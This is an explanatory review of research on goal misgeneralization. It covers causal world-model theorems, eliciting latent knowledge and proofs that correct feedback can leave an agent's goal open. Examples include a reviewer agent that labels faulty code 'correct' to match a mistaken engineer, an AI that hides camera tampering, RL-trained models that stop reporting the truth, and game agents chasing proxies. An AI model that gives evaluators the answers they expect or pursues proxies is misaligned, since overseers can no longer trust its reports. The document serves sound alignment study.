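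Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here δ is a failure rate. They prove that the agent's policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a transition has a probability of 0.2 and the agent's failure rate is 10%. The error in the estimate of that probability is then at most 0.19 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.06 for depth 101. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate knowledge of their environment. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that only aims at the next state may reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal.

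The proof again relies on choices between alternatives. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways, and the agent's choice shows which one is more likely to succeed. By repeating this with many such pairs, the observer can estimate the probability of each transition.

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older methods. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to infer a goal. Their own method uses a policy and a goal to recover a world model. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so a world model alone does not determine the goal.

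This is especially clear when the goal is an input. The maintenance robot could be given the goal of reaching a state where the machine works or one where it is broken, and the same transition probabilities would serve for both. Taking the goal as an input does not guarantee that designers can avoid goal misgeneralization by asking for what they want, because the theorem assumes that the agent competently pursues every goal it receives. If the chest agent learned to respond to "open the chest" by carrying its key to the lamp, it would violate this assumption as soon as the lamp and the chest were in different places. The theorem also defines each goal exactly, in terms of states and actions, whereas training may not settle what an instruction means.

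### When the world model fails too

The argument that an agent can be competent and still pursue the wrong goal assumes that its competence transfers to new situations. The theorems show what an agent must know if its competence transfers, but not that it will. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested learned world models with new goals and found that the models often fail.

One base task, Push-T, requires an agent to push a block into a target position. In recordings of experts, an agent that is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A world model can therefore predict what happens next in these recordings while making little use of the action. In the new task, Avoid-T, the agent has to keep away from the block. This requires only familiar movements through familiar positions, but a world model trained on Push-T does poorly.

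In causal terms, the world model has learned what usually follows a situation instead of what would follow an intervention on the action. To test for this, Nam and colleagues kept the state the same, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. In all four base environments, it changed less in regions where the experts' goal strongly constrained their behaviour. This suggests that the models partly relied on the experts' habits, although low sensitivity to actions does not prove that a prediction is wrong.

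The full benchmark contains eight new tasks based on the four original ones. Nam and colleagues checked that the individual positions and actions were within the range of the training data and that only their combinations were unusual. They tested five world models that learn from images, along with three simpler predictors that receive the true state directly.

The results from the simpler predictors show that the failures are not only problems of vision. Planning with these predictors worked as well as before or better when the new task involved moving through free space, but it always got worse when the task required precise contact with objects. In those contact tasks, prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The models that learned from images generally deteriorated more. In one task that only involved moving between two rooms, their predictions improved but their plans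 still failed more often. Accurate prediction is therefore not a reliable sign that an agent can use its model to reach a new goal.

These results do not contradict the theorems, because a world model that fails after a change of goal cannot support the robust agent the theorems describe. The models in the benchmark learned from narrow sets of expert recordings, so the results are weak evidence of how well the most capable current agents transfer their skills. Nam and colleagues point out that training need not cover every combination of states and actions. If each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, a model that has correctly learned those smaller relationships can combine them in new ways.

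The results do affect how to interpret an agent's mistakes. Suppose designers move the lamp, and the chest agent carries its key to the lamp and stops. Its goal might be to reach the lamp, or it might be trying to open the chest while its world model wrongly predicts that taking the key to the lamp will open it. The designers could check what the world model predicts would happen if the agent took the key to each place. If it correctly predicts that the chest will open only when the agent takes the key to the chest, and the agent still goes to the lamp, a faulty world model does not explain the mistake.

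## A proof that correct feedback can leave the goal open

Designers who see the chest agent stop at the lamp might learn more if they could ask it what it had expected to happen. But an agent has to learn to answer questions, just as it has to learn to open chests, and it can learn the wrong goal for either task. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues use this problem to prove that correct feedback can leave an agent's goal open even when its world model is correct.

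### Asking an AI what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A learned predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos they would rate highly. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must account for such tampering to get the footage right, but the people rating the video cannot see that it happened.

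Getting an AI to report such facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. A simple approach is to add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. Developers would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope it also answers correctly when people are unsure.

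Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. If a thief walks out with the diamond in full view of the camera, both answer that it is gone. If the thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

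### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. Suppose someone asks an agent about a variable Y and it gives the answer D. The answer is truthful if D is the actual value of Y. It is honest if D is the value the agent considers most probable:

P_A(Y = D | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y | o) for every possible value y

Here P_A is the probability according to the agent's own world model, and o is what the agent observes.

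The paper's example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who repeats one of their rare mistakes is honest but not truthful. A second referee, who has linesmen who are never wrong but overrules them because he believes they have taken bribes, is also honest but not truthful. The first referee lacked information, and the second had a wrong model of the situation.

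Developers can reward true answers when they know the truth. They usually cannot reward honest answers directly, because they can't reliably tell what the agent believes. Theorem 4.1 shows that this doesn't matter if the agent's observations are enough to determine the answer and its regret is low enough. Its best guess is then always correct, so the honest answer is also the true one. The proof relies on the earlier theorem that robust agents have accurate causal models.

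The distinction does matter for language models, because they are often wrong. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to say whether their previous answers were true. One experiment used hard questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. Some of the training data correctly labelled these answers false, so the model learned to call its own belief false. With these correct labels, most of the improvement in honesty on other tasks disappeared. Labels that matched the model's mistaken beliefs preserved much more of the improvement.

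### Definitions for the proof

The main result concerns very capable agents, for which honesty and truth coincide in training. As in the earlier theorems, an agent is a function that takes a situation and returns a policy, and each situation is an intervention on the environment. Let S be the set of training situations, U the training objective and Ũ some other utility. Friedl and colleagues use four definitions:

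- An agent is robustly capable on S with respect to U if its policy is optimal for U in every situation in S.
- The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if the two utilities have the same set of optimal policies in every situation in S.
- Ũ substantially diverges from U if there is some situation in which every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U.
- An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is robustly capable on S with respect to U, but in new situations it is robustly capable with respect to Ũ and very suboptimal for U.

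Like the one by Shah and colleagues, the last definition excludes agents that fail because they lack a skill. It does not specify how bad "very suboptimal" is, so it has the same gap that Marklund and colleagues found in earlier definitions.

The word "every" in the definition of divergence matters. Suppose the sensor in the chest's lid works in all the training rooms, and Ũ rewards the sensor's signal. In a new room, the sensor is wired backwards and signals only while the lid is shut. Every policy that is optimal for Ũ leaves the chest shut there, so the two utilities substantially diverge. If the sensor were instead stuck on, the agent would get the signal whatever it did. Some policies that are optimal for Ũ would still open the chest, so that room alone would not establish divergence.

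### Lemma 1 and its proof

A training strategy consists of a utility function that developers can calculate from what they observe, a way to collect data, and an algorithm that uses the data to train an agent. Lemma 1 says:

*Suppose a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U. If the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralizes its goal and optimizes Ũ in new situations.*

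The proof constructs such an agent:

1. Since Ũ substantially diverges from U, there is a situation σ̃ in which every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. This situation cannot be in S, because the two utilities have the same optimal policies there.
2. Take an agent that is robustly capable with respect to Ũ in every possible situation, and whose world model is correct except for the utility.
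3. In each training situation, this agent's policy is optimal for Ũ. Because of the ambiguity, it is also optimal for U.
4. The agent is therefore robustly capable on S with respect to U, so the training strategy may output it.
5. In σ̃, the agent still follows a policy that is optimal for Ũ, which is very suboptimal for U. It has misgeneralized its goal.

Step 2 matters most for the argument about causal knowledge. The agent is right about every chance variable and about what every intervention would do. Under the conditions of the earlier theorems, its robustness practically guarantees this. When those conditions do not hold, such an agent still exists and the proof can use it, so the lemma also covers agents whose decisions change their environment, like the chest agent.

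An agent with the intended goal and an agent with a different goal could have exactly the same world model, so no test of the world model alone could distinguish them.

The proof also works without full ambiguity, as long as the two utilities share one optimal policy in each training situation. An agent that follows the shared policies will get the maximum score on both. Suppose an agent's goal is to open the chest while standing on the same side as the lamp. Opening it from the other side is optimal for the intended goal but not for this one, so the two goals have different sets of optimal policies. Training could still produce this agent, because it always opens the chest.

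### The code reviewer

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to an agent that labels programs as correct or faulty. A human engineer reviews each program, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its label matches the engineer's judgement and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the training set contains 1,000 programs, all simple enough for the engineer to judge correctly. The agent then has to label 100 adversarial programs, which contain failures designed to be hard to spot, and the engineer would be wrong about 80 of them. Consider one agent that reports the truth and another that predicts what the engineer will say:

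| | Agent that reports the truth | Agent that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Training: labels that are true | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Training: labels that match the engineer | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Adversarial: labels that are true | 100 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Adversarial: labels that match the engineer | 20 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

On the adversarial programs, the agent that predicts the engineer does worse than random guessing, which would get about 50 of the 100 right. This can happen even if the agent completely understands both the programs and the engineer. With the same understanding and the other goal, it would label all 100 correctly.

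Friedl and colleagues call an agent of this kind an evaluation simulator. The term extends "human simulator" to cases where the evaluator is another AI or a set of automated tests. Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but does in at least one other situation. With such an evaluator, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

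To prove this, Friedl and colleagues let U reward the answer most likely to be true given the agent's observations, and let Ũ reward any answer that matches the evaluator's. The two have the same optimal policies in training because the evaluator is always right there. They differ in the situation where the evaluator is wrong, so Lemma 1 applies.

The theorem holds even if the evaluator rarely makes mistakes. If the engineer were wrong about only one adversarial program in 100, the evaluation simulator would still label the other 99 correctly, so the practical danger would be much smaller. The proof would still work, because it can use a situation made up entirely of programs the engineer gets wrong.

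In causal terms, the verdict is a downstream proxy:

state of the program → engineer's verdict → reward

An evaluation simulator departs from what the developers intended but never from the literal training reward, because the training program only checks whether the label matches the verdict.

### Mistakes during training

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator's feedback is perfect, while Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator that makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

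Suppose the engineer approves 70% of programs with a certain rounding error, and the agent can tell that they are all faulty. Labelling them "correct" gets an average reward of 0.7, because it agrees with the engineer 70% of the time, and labelling them "faulty" gets 0.3. An agent that maximizes reward will therefore call them correct. Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the engineer misjudged a random 10% of all programs, a true label would get 0.9 on average and a false one 0.1, so the agent would still report the truth.

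By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. This is much stronger than Theorem 5.2, which shows only that training may produce one. Theorem 5.1 also implies that adding harder programs to the training set can backfire if the same engineer has to judge them.

The least secure step in the proof is the claim that the agent doesn't believe its own answer, which Friedl and colleagues need in order to show that the answer is dishonest. They rely on the theorem that agents robust to every mixture of local interventions have accurate world models. But their definition of robust capability can cover the training situations alone. An agent that is optimal only in those situations might believe that rounding errors are harmless, in which case its answers would be honest but wrong. Lemma 1 and Theorem 5.2 avoid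 this problem because they require only that one agent with a correct world model exists.

Real learners also do not always copy their evaluator's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) builds on a 2023 experiment in which a GPT-4-level model learned from a GPT-2-level model's labels. The stronger model closed a substantial part of the performance gap between the two, even though its training rewarded it for matching the weaker model's labels.

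A stronger student model may outperform its teacher because training stopped before the student had fully absorbed the teacher's errors. The 2026 paper shows mathematically that the number of labelled examples alone can produce this effect. In some conditions, the student outperforms its teacher only when this number falls within a certain range, while in others a large enough student keeps benefiting from more labels. Theorem 5.1 does not cover these students because they are not optimal at predicting the labels, but it does give reason for concern about training that gets closer to that optimum.

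### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

If training may produce either of two agents, developers might try to work out which one they have by watching it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an outside observer can conclude from seeing the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility in training. They assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that it chooses whatever its world model predicts will be best, and that this model is correct about the effects of each decision in the training environment.

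In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. The utility is 1 if a biological marker indicates that the patient is healthy and 0 otherwise. The results also depend on blood pressure, which is at a certain level in 40% of patients. Of all patients in training, 40% both have this blood pressure and respond to treatment under A, compared with 20% under B. The AI will now treat people who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at this level.

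The observer does not know what the AI expects for the other 60% of patients once their blood pressure changes. In the worst case for A, the AI expects A to fail for all of them and B to work for all of them. Its expected success rates would then be 0.4 for A and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for B, which puts A behind by 0.4. In the worst case for B, the AI expects the reverse, and the rates would be 0.2 for B and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for A, which puts B behind by 0.8. Since the AI could prefer either treatment, the observer cannot rule out either one.

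Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The medical AI is neither, and the observer would know even less if the new conditions had been rare in training. If only 4% of patients had the relevant blood pressure and the treatments worked as well for them as before, the two bounds would be −0.94 and −0.98. Utilities range from 0 to 1, so a bound of −1 would provide no information.

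All of this assumes that the observer knows the AI's goal. Suppose the AI has instead developed its own concept of health, Y*, which usually agrees with the marker Y. The observer knows only that when the marker indicates health, Y* does too with a probability of at least α:

P(Y* = 1 | Y = 1) ≥ α

This has to hold for both treatments at every level of blood pressure. With α = 0.9, the AI must expect A to succeed by its own standard for at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of patients. B could succeed for all patients, because the observer does not know what value Y* takes for patients whose marker indicates illness. The lower bound for A is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. The same calculation for B gives 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

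| What the observer knows about the AI's goal | Lowest possible advantage of A over B | Lowest possible advantage of B over A |
|---|---|---|
| It is the marker | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| It agrees with the marker, α = 0.9 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing (α = 0) | −1 | −1 |

When α is 0, the AI's concept of health could be anything, so the marker's values in training are no evidence of what the AI is trying to achieve. Even α = 1 would give only −0.6 and −0.8, because agreement about healthy patients does not ensure agreement about ill ones.

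An observer who sees only decisions and marker readings cannot measure how closely Y* follows the marker, so they have to assume a value for α. Even a close match in training may not last. For example, the engineer's verdict matched the truth for all 1,000 training programs but only 20 of the adversarial ones. The bounds allow for this by assuming nothing about what the AI expects for patients whose circumstances have changed, which is partly why they are so wide.

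Other realistic complications make prediction even harder. If the AI's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer cannot rule out any decision. They note that one could ask a language model what it would do, but that its answer may not match its behaviour. Theorem 5.2 gives a specific reason for this doubt, since training could have taught the model to give the answers its evaluators would accept.

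### How often the wrong goal results

Lemma 1 shows that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal, but not how likely this is. The lemma would still be true if a training method produced the intended agent in 999 runs out of 1,000. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either, so "may" means that the developers can't rule the outcome out. The lemma's conclusion is close to the assumption of indifference. The proof's main contribution is to show that an agent with a correct world model and the wrong goal is among the agents that get full marks.

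The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. The theorem doesn't establish this for strategies that tend to find one kind of agent rather than another. A training algorithm can have such a tendency even if it scores only behaviour, perhaps because one kind of agent is simpler for a network to learn. Experiments with mazes have found that real training does favour some goals over others.

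Developers could also try to make training favor an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing complex reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. This could fail if the predictor's model of the world is so large and unfamiliar that translating it is even more complex than simulating a human. They also consider penalizing reporters that rely on facts the predictor computes late, such as the final video. But a thief might disable the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. The predictor could then predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can predict whether the diamond will be safe. These counterexamples do not show that either penalty would usually fail.

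There is some evidence that preferences of this kind can be unstable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models examples of claims that were obviously true or obviously false, so the labels fitted both "is true" and "sounds true". They then tested the models on surprising facts, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. When they compared versions of the same model saved at different points in training, they found that it had switched repeatedly between the two rules.

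In a similar test, the answers to a series of sums happened to be 1, 2 and 3, and a model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Larger models generally did better but still switched back and forth on harder tasks.

These tests concern rules that models infer from a prompt, not lasting goals. But Wen and colleagues also took versions of a model saved at different points in training and fine-tuned them on insecure code. The same data made some versions more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely. How a model generalizes can therefore depend on when fine-tuning begins, so a good result from one training run is weak evidence about the next.

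Developers may be able to learn more by examining the network itself as well as its behaviour, and the impossibility result does not rule this out. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on logic problems about whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. In ten cases, the models stopped reporting the truth. Even then, when a simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activity compared a statement that followed with one that did not, it ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time.

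The information was still in the network but had become harder to use. With its original cutoff, the classifier wrongly accepted 55–98% of the statements that did not follow, as the models themselves now did. In runs that ended with an honest model, the classifier was 91–99.6% accurate with the same cutoff. To correct the cutoff for a dishonest model, developers would need some problems whose answers they already knew.

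## Agents that treat a means as an end

Lemma 1 shows that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal, and experiments by Langosco and colleagues show that it sometimes does. The researchers modified games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically, and trained networks to play them from screen pixels. The agents practised on 100,000 levels over 200 million time steps, enough variety for them to learn to navigate levels they had never seen.

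The agents in CoinRun and two maze games pursued things that only accompanied the reward, while the agent in a game with keys and chests pursued something that helped cause the reward.

### Coins, cheese and coloured lines

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

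An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that the average reward was nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible. In both studies, varying the coin's position during training greatly reduced the failure.

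In the training levels, moving right leads to reward because the agent has to move right to reach the coin. Reaching the wall is correlated with reward but does not cause it, since the agent would get nothing for touching the wall if the coin were removed. Moving right is a means to reward that works only when the coin is to the agent's right. If the coin were in the middle of the level, moving right would help only until the agent reached it.

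In the first maze game, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. In the second maze game, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not use position as a proxy. When the test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to get there. This counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in the training levels could have settled which they wanted.

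Designers can expose these proxies the same way as the lamp in the chest rooms, by moving the coin or the cheese, or by changing the colour of the line.

### Different proxies within one agent

The agents in these games output a policy and a value estimate, which predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training uses the estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, only the policy chooses actions.

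Langosco and colleagues examined both outputs in CoinRun. They first collected value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage, so the value estimate also tracked the wrong thing.

The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The designers had rewarded it for reaching the coin, but in a typical episode its value estimate peaked just before the wall. An agent that sought the highest estimated value would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it after passing through. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far.

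The network may have given low estimates beyond the wall partly because it had never seen images of that area, but the policy still did not follow those estimates. Correcting what an agent's network predicts about reward therefore may not repair its goal. A planning agent would use a corrected reward model in its next plan, but in an agent like this one, a corrected value estimate can affect behaviour only through further training of the policy, which may still learn a different proxy.

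### Keys and chests

The keys and chests game takes place in a maze. When the agent touches a key, the key goes into its inventory. When it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although it had no use for half of them. Sometimes it headed for the keys shown in the inventory display at the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, leaving chests unopened.

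This is the clearest case for the argument about causal knowledge, because the keys really did cause the reward. With k keys and c chests, an agent can open at most min(k, c) chests. Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests, and a test maze has six keys and three chests. The table shows how many chests the agent could open in each, and how this number would change if someone added or removed an object:

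| Change to the maze | Training maze (3 keys, 6 chests) | Test maze (6 keys, 3 chests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| One more key | 4 | 3 |
| One fewer key | 2 | 3 |
| One more chest | 3 | 4 |
| One fewer chest | 3 | 2 |

In the training maze, adding or removing a key changes the possible reward, while adding or removing a chest makes no difference. An investigator would correctly conclude that keys limit the reward. Another intervention, such as jamming the locks, would show that keys lead to reward only by opening chests, which makes them an upstream proxy. But keys would still be a cause of reward, unlike the corner, which can be ruled out as a cause by moving the cheese.

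An agent whose goal is to have keys could know that three of the six keys in the test maze will never open anything and still collect all six.

The experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that training on a correct reward can produce an agent that seeks keys. They did not test what the network had learned about causes, and its attempts to reach the inventory display suggest that it responded partly to the way keys look. The argument that better causal knowledge would not correct the agent's goal comes from the structure of the game.

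### Why training did not correct the agent

An agent that values keys behaves slightly differently from the ideal agent even when keys are scarce. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines this in a version of the game with a 13 × 13 grid and up to ten keys and ten chests. It compares the intended goal with a proxy goal that rewards each key with 1 − η and each chest with η, where η is between 0 and 1.

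With three keys and ten chests, an agent with the proxy goal of collecting keys picks them up a little too early but still opens chests. With ten keys and three chests, it usually makes long detours to collect every key within reach, which delays opening the chests. The optimal policies for collecting keys and for opening chests are therefore nearly the same in the first kind of level but clearly different in the second.

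"Nearly the same" is not full goal-environment ambiguity, so a perfect training process could in principle detect the difference. But the discount factor in the original experiment was 0.999, so a small detour that delays opening a chest by 20 steps reduces the chest's value by only about 2% (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98). Training therefore gives little advantage to an agent that avoids such delays.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys may also be easier to learn as a goal, because a proxy that gives more frequent feedback than the intended goal can be simpler to pursue. They compare this to evolution, which selected for having descendants but left people wanting food. They did not test this explanation for the key-collecting agent, and a different network or training method might have learned to value chests.

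### Shields, questions and trees

Shah and colleagues describe another upstream proxy in a game called Monster Gridworld. The agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time it collides with a monster. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster, and the agent loses nothing. Picking up a shield earns no reward, but each shield can prevent a loss.

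The researchers trained one group of agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then let them play for 200 steps. These agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and they got fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. They still collected some apples, so their behaviour was between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields.

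During training, the agents received rewards when they ate apples but not when they picked up shields. An agent that compared these events could have worked out that shields had no reward of their own. But agents that always put shields first also did well in short episodes, so training did not have to produce an agent that used this evidence. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

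Shah and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gopher, an older language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown variables. In each example, the computer asked the user for the missing values and then gave the answer. Gopher generalized well to expressions with one or three unknowns. But when told to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked, "What's 6?" Asking the user is a means of finding unknown values, but Gopher did it even when the expression had no unknowns. This case involved no reward, so it fits only their broader definition of goal misgeneralization.

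A means can also become harmful when an agent gets too good at it. In another of their games, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped down, and new trees grew more often when more were standing. With nine trees left, the chance of a new one on each step was about 29%. With one tree left, it was about 9%, and with none it was one in a million. Early in training, the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it was skilled enough to clear the whole forest, its reward fell to near zero and stayed there for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, a cleared forest never recovered.

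### The cost of valuing a means

An agent may waste only a few steps by collecting a spare key, but it can lose nearly everything by clearing a forest. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies why the losses differ. In the paper, the reward function itself rewards a means as well as the end, which is misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization. But the calculations apply to any agent that competently maximizes such a mixture, whether it got that goal from bad feedback or by misgeneralizing from good feedback.

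Their main example has three states. The agent earns 0 in a common state, −1 at the means and a large reward M at the end. It has two actions, "move" and "stay":

- In the common state, "move" takes the agent to the means with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- At the means, "move" takes it to the end.
- From the end, it always returns to the common state.
- "Stay" keeps it in the common state or at the means.

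Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end before starting again. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that goes to the means and stays there earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible.

Now suppose that a proxy reward function is correct about the common state and the end, but assigns 1 to the means instead of −1:

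| Policy | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Go to the means and stay | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the proxy will stay at the means forever, even though it knows that the end is one step away and is worth 20 times as much by the proxy's own standard. It stays because it also knows that going to the end would commit it to another long wait in the common state.

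The outcome switches abruptly from the best to the worst when the proxy reward for the means exceeds Mε/(1 + ε), which is about 0.198 here. At a reward of 0.19, the agent still does exactly what the designers want, but at 0.20 it stays at the means. A small error in a goal can therefore have no visible effect until it passes a threshold.

### Conflating reward and value

Marklund and colleagues define this kind of error using the difference between reward and value. The reward r is what a state is worth in itself. Its value V* also includes what it leads to. In their definition, V* is the expected total of all future rewards under the best policy, with the best possible average reward r* subtracted at each step:

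V*(s) = E[Σₜ (r(Sₜ) − r*)], starting from state s

To make sure that this sum is well defined, they discount later terms slightly and let the discount factor approach 1.

In the example, the means is worth about 18.6 more than the common state by this measure, because an agent at the means has already finished the wait. It has avoided 100 steps that would each have fallen 0.186 short of the average. The end is worth about 19.8 more than the common state.

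A proxy reward function r̂ conflates reward and value to a degree β if

cr̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive number c and some number k, with β above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k allow for changes of scale and starting point, which do not affect the choice of policy. When β is close to 0, the proxy is nearly correct. When β is 1, it treats value as if it were reward. The proxy that assigns 1 to the means has a β of about 0.10.

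Theorem 1 shows that even slight conflation of reward and value can give every policy that maximizes the proxy an average true reward of −1. In the extended version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that this happens if the proxy always conflates the two to at least some minimum degree β* > 0, however small, and if M > 9/β*² and ε < β*/3. For β* = 0.1, this means an M above 900 and an ε below about 0.033.

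These conditions are much stricter than the example requires. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.06. As ε approaches 0, the value of the means relative to the common state approaches M − 1, so the conflated reward for the means approaches −(1 − β) + β(M − 1) = βM − 1. This exceeds the reward for waiting in the common state whenever β is above 1/M. The threshold falls as M grows, so an agent with a more valuable end settles for the means at a lower level of conflation.

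### How people's choices can produce the error

Designers sometimes reward means on purpose, because frequent rewards help an agent learn faster. But a reward function learned from human feedback can also end up rewarding means. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm learns a reward function that explains their choices. The algorithm assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with more reward.

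Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Someone who sees the agent arrive at the means might prefer this to seeing it wait in the common state, because a reward of 20 is now one step away. In their model, the probability of choosing clip h over clip h′ is

σ(R(h) + V*(last state of h) − R(h′) − V*(last state of h′))

Here R is the total reward in a clip before its last state, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

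Theorem 2 covers clips of a single step. Each comparison starts from one state and shows two possible next states, so the reward in the starting state cancels out and the person's choice depends only on the value of the next states. The algorithm attributes the choice to the reward in those next states instead. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward function equals V* plus a constant, so β is 1.

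Theorem 3 applies this result to the three-state example. An agent that maximizes the learned reward function has an average true reward of −1 whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

For ε = 0.01, this threshold is about 1.01. The end has to be worth more than 1 to outweigh the penalty for the means, so with an ε this small, the theorem covers almost every case in which the end is worth reaching. With M = 20, the learned reward is about 18.6 per step for staying at the means, compared with 0.38 for always moving.

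In this example, the people who compare the clips correctly judge that the means leads to the end, and the agent correctly predicts the result of every action. The error is in the algorithm's assumption about what the people's choices mean. Longer clips would contain more of the reward itself and produce a mixture of reward and value, but by Theorem 1 a mixture can still be bad enough to be a problem.

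### When an agent gets stuck

Theorems 1 and 3 apply only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real reward functions. They suggest that the problem is likely to arise more widely when the agent cannot often return to high-reward states and can often visit some state that has high value but a reward well below average.

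By this standard, keys and chests is a fairly safe environment. Each key disappears from the maze when the agent picks it up, so an agent that wants keys eventually runs out of them and opens chests instead. The exception is the keys in the inventory display, which the agent could never collect. The episodes in which it left chests unopened for good were those in which it kept pursuing these keys.

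To finish a level in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder and get a key. In a 2018 experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder, where it could keep collecting the learned reward. Finishing the level would have ended the game and all further reward. A video of the experiment shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which supports the explanation that the reward function had learned to reward being near the key.

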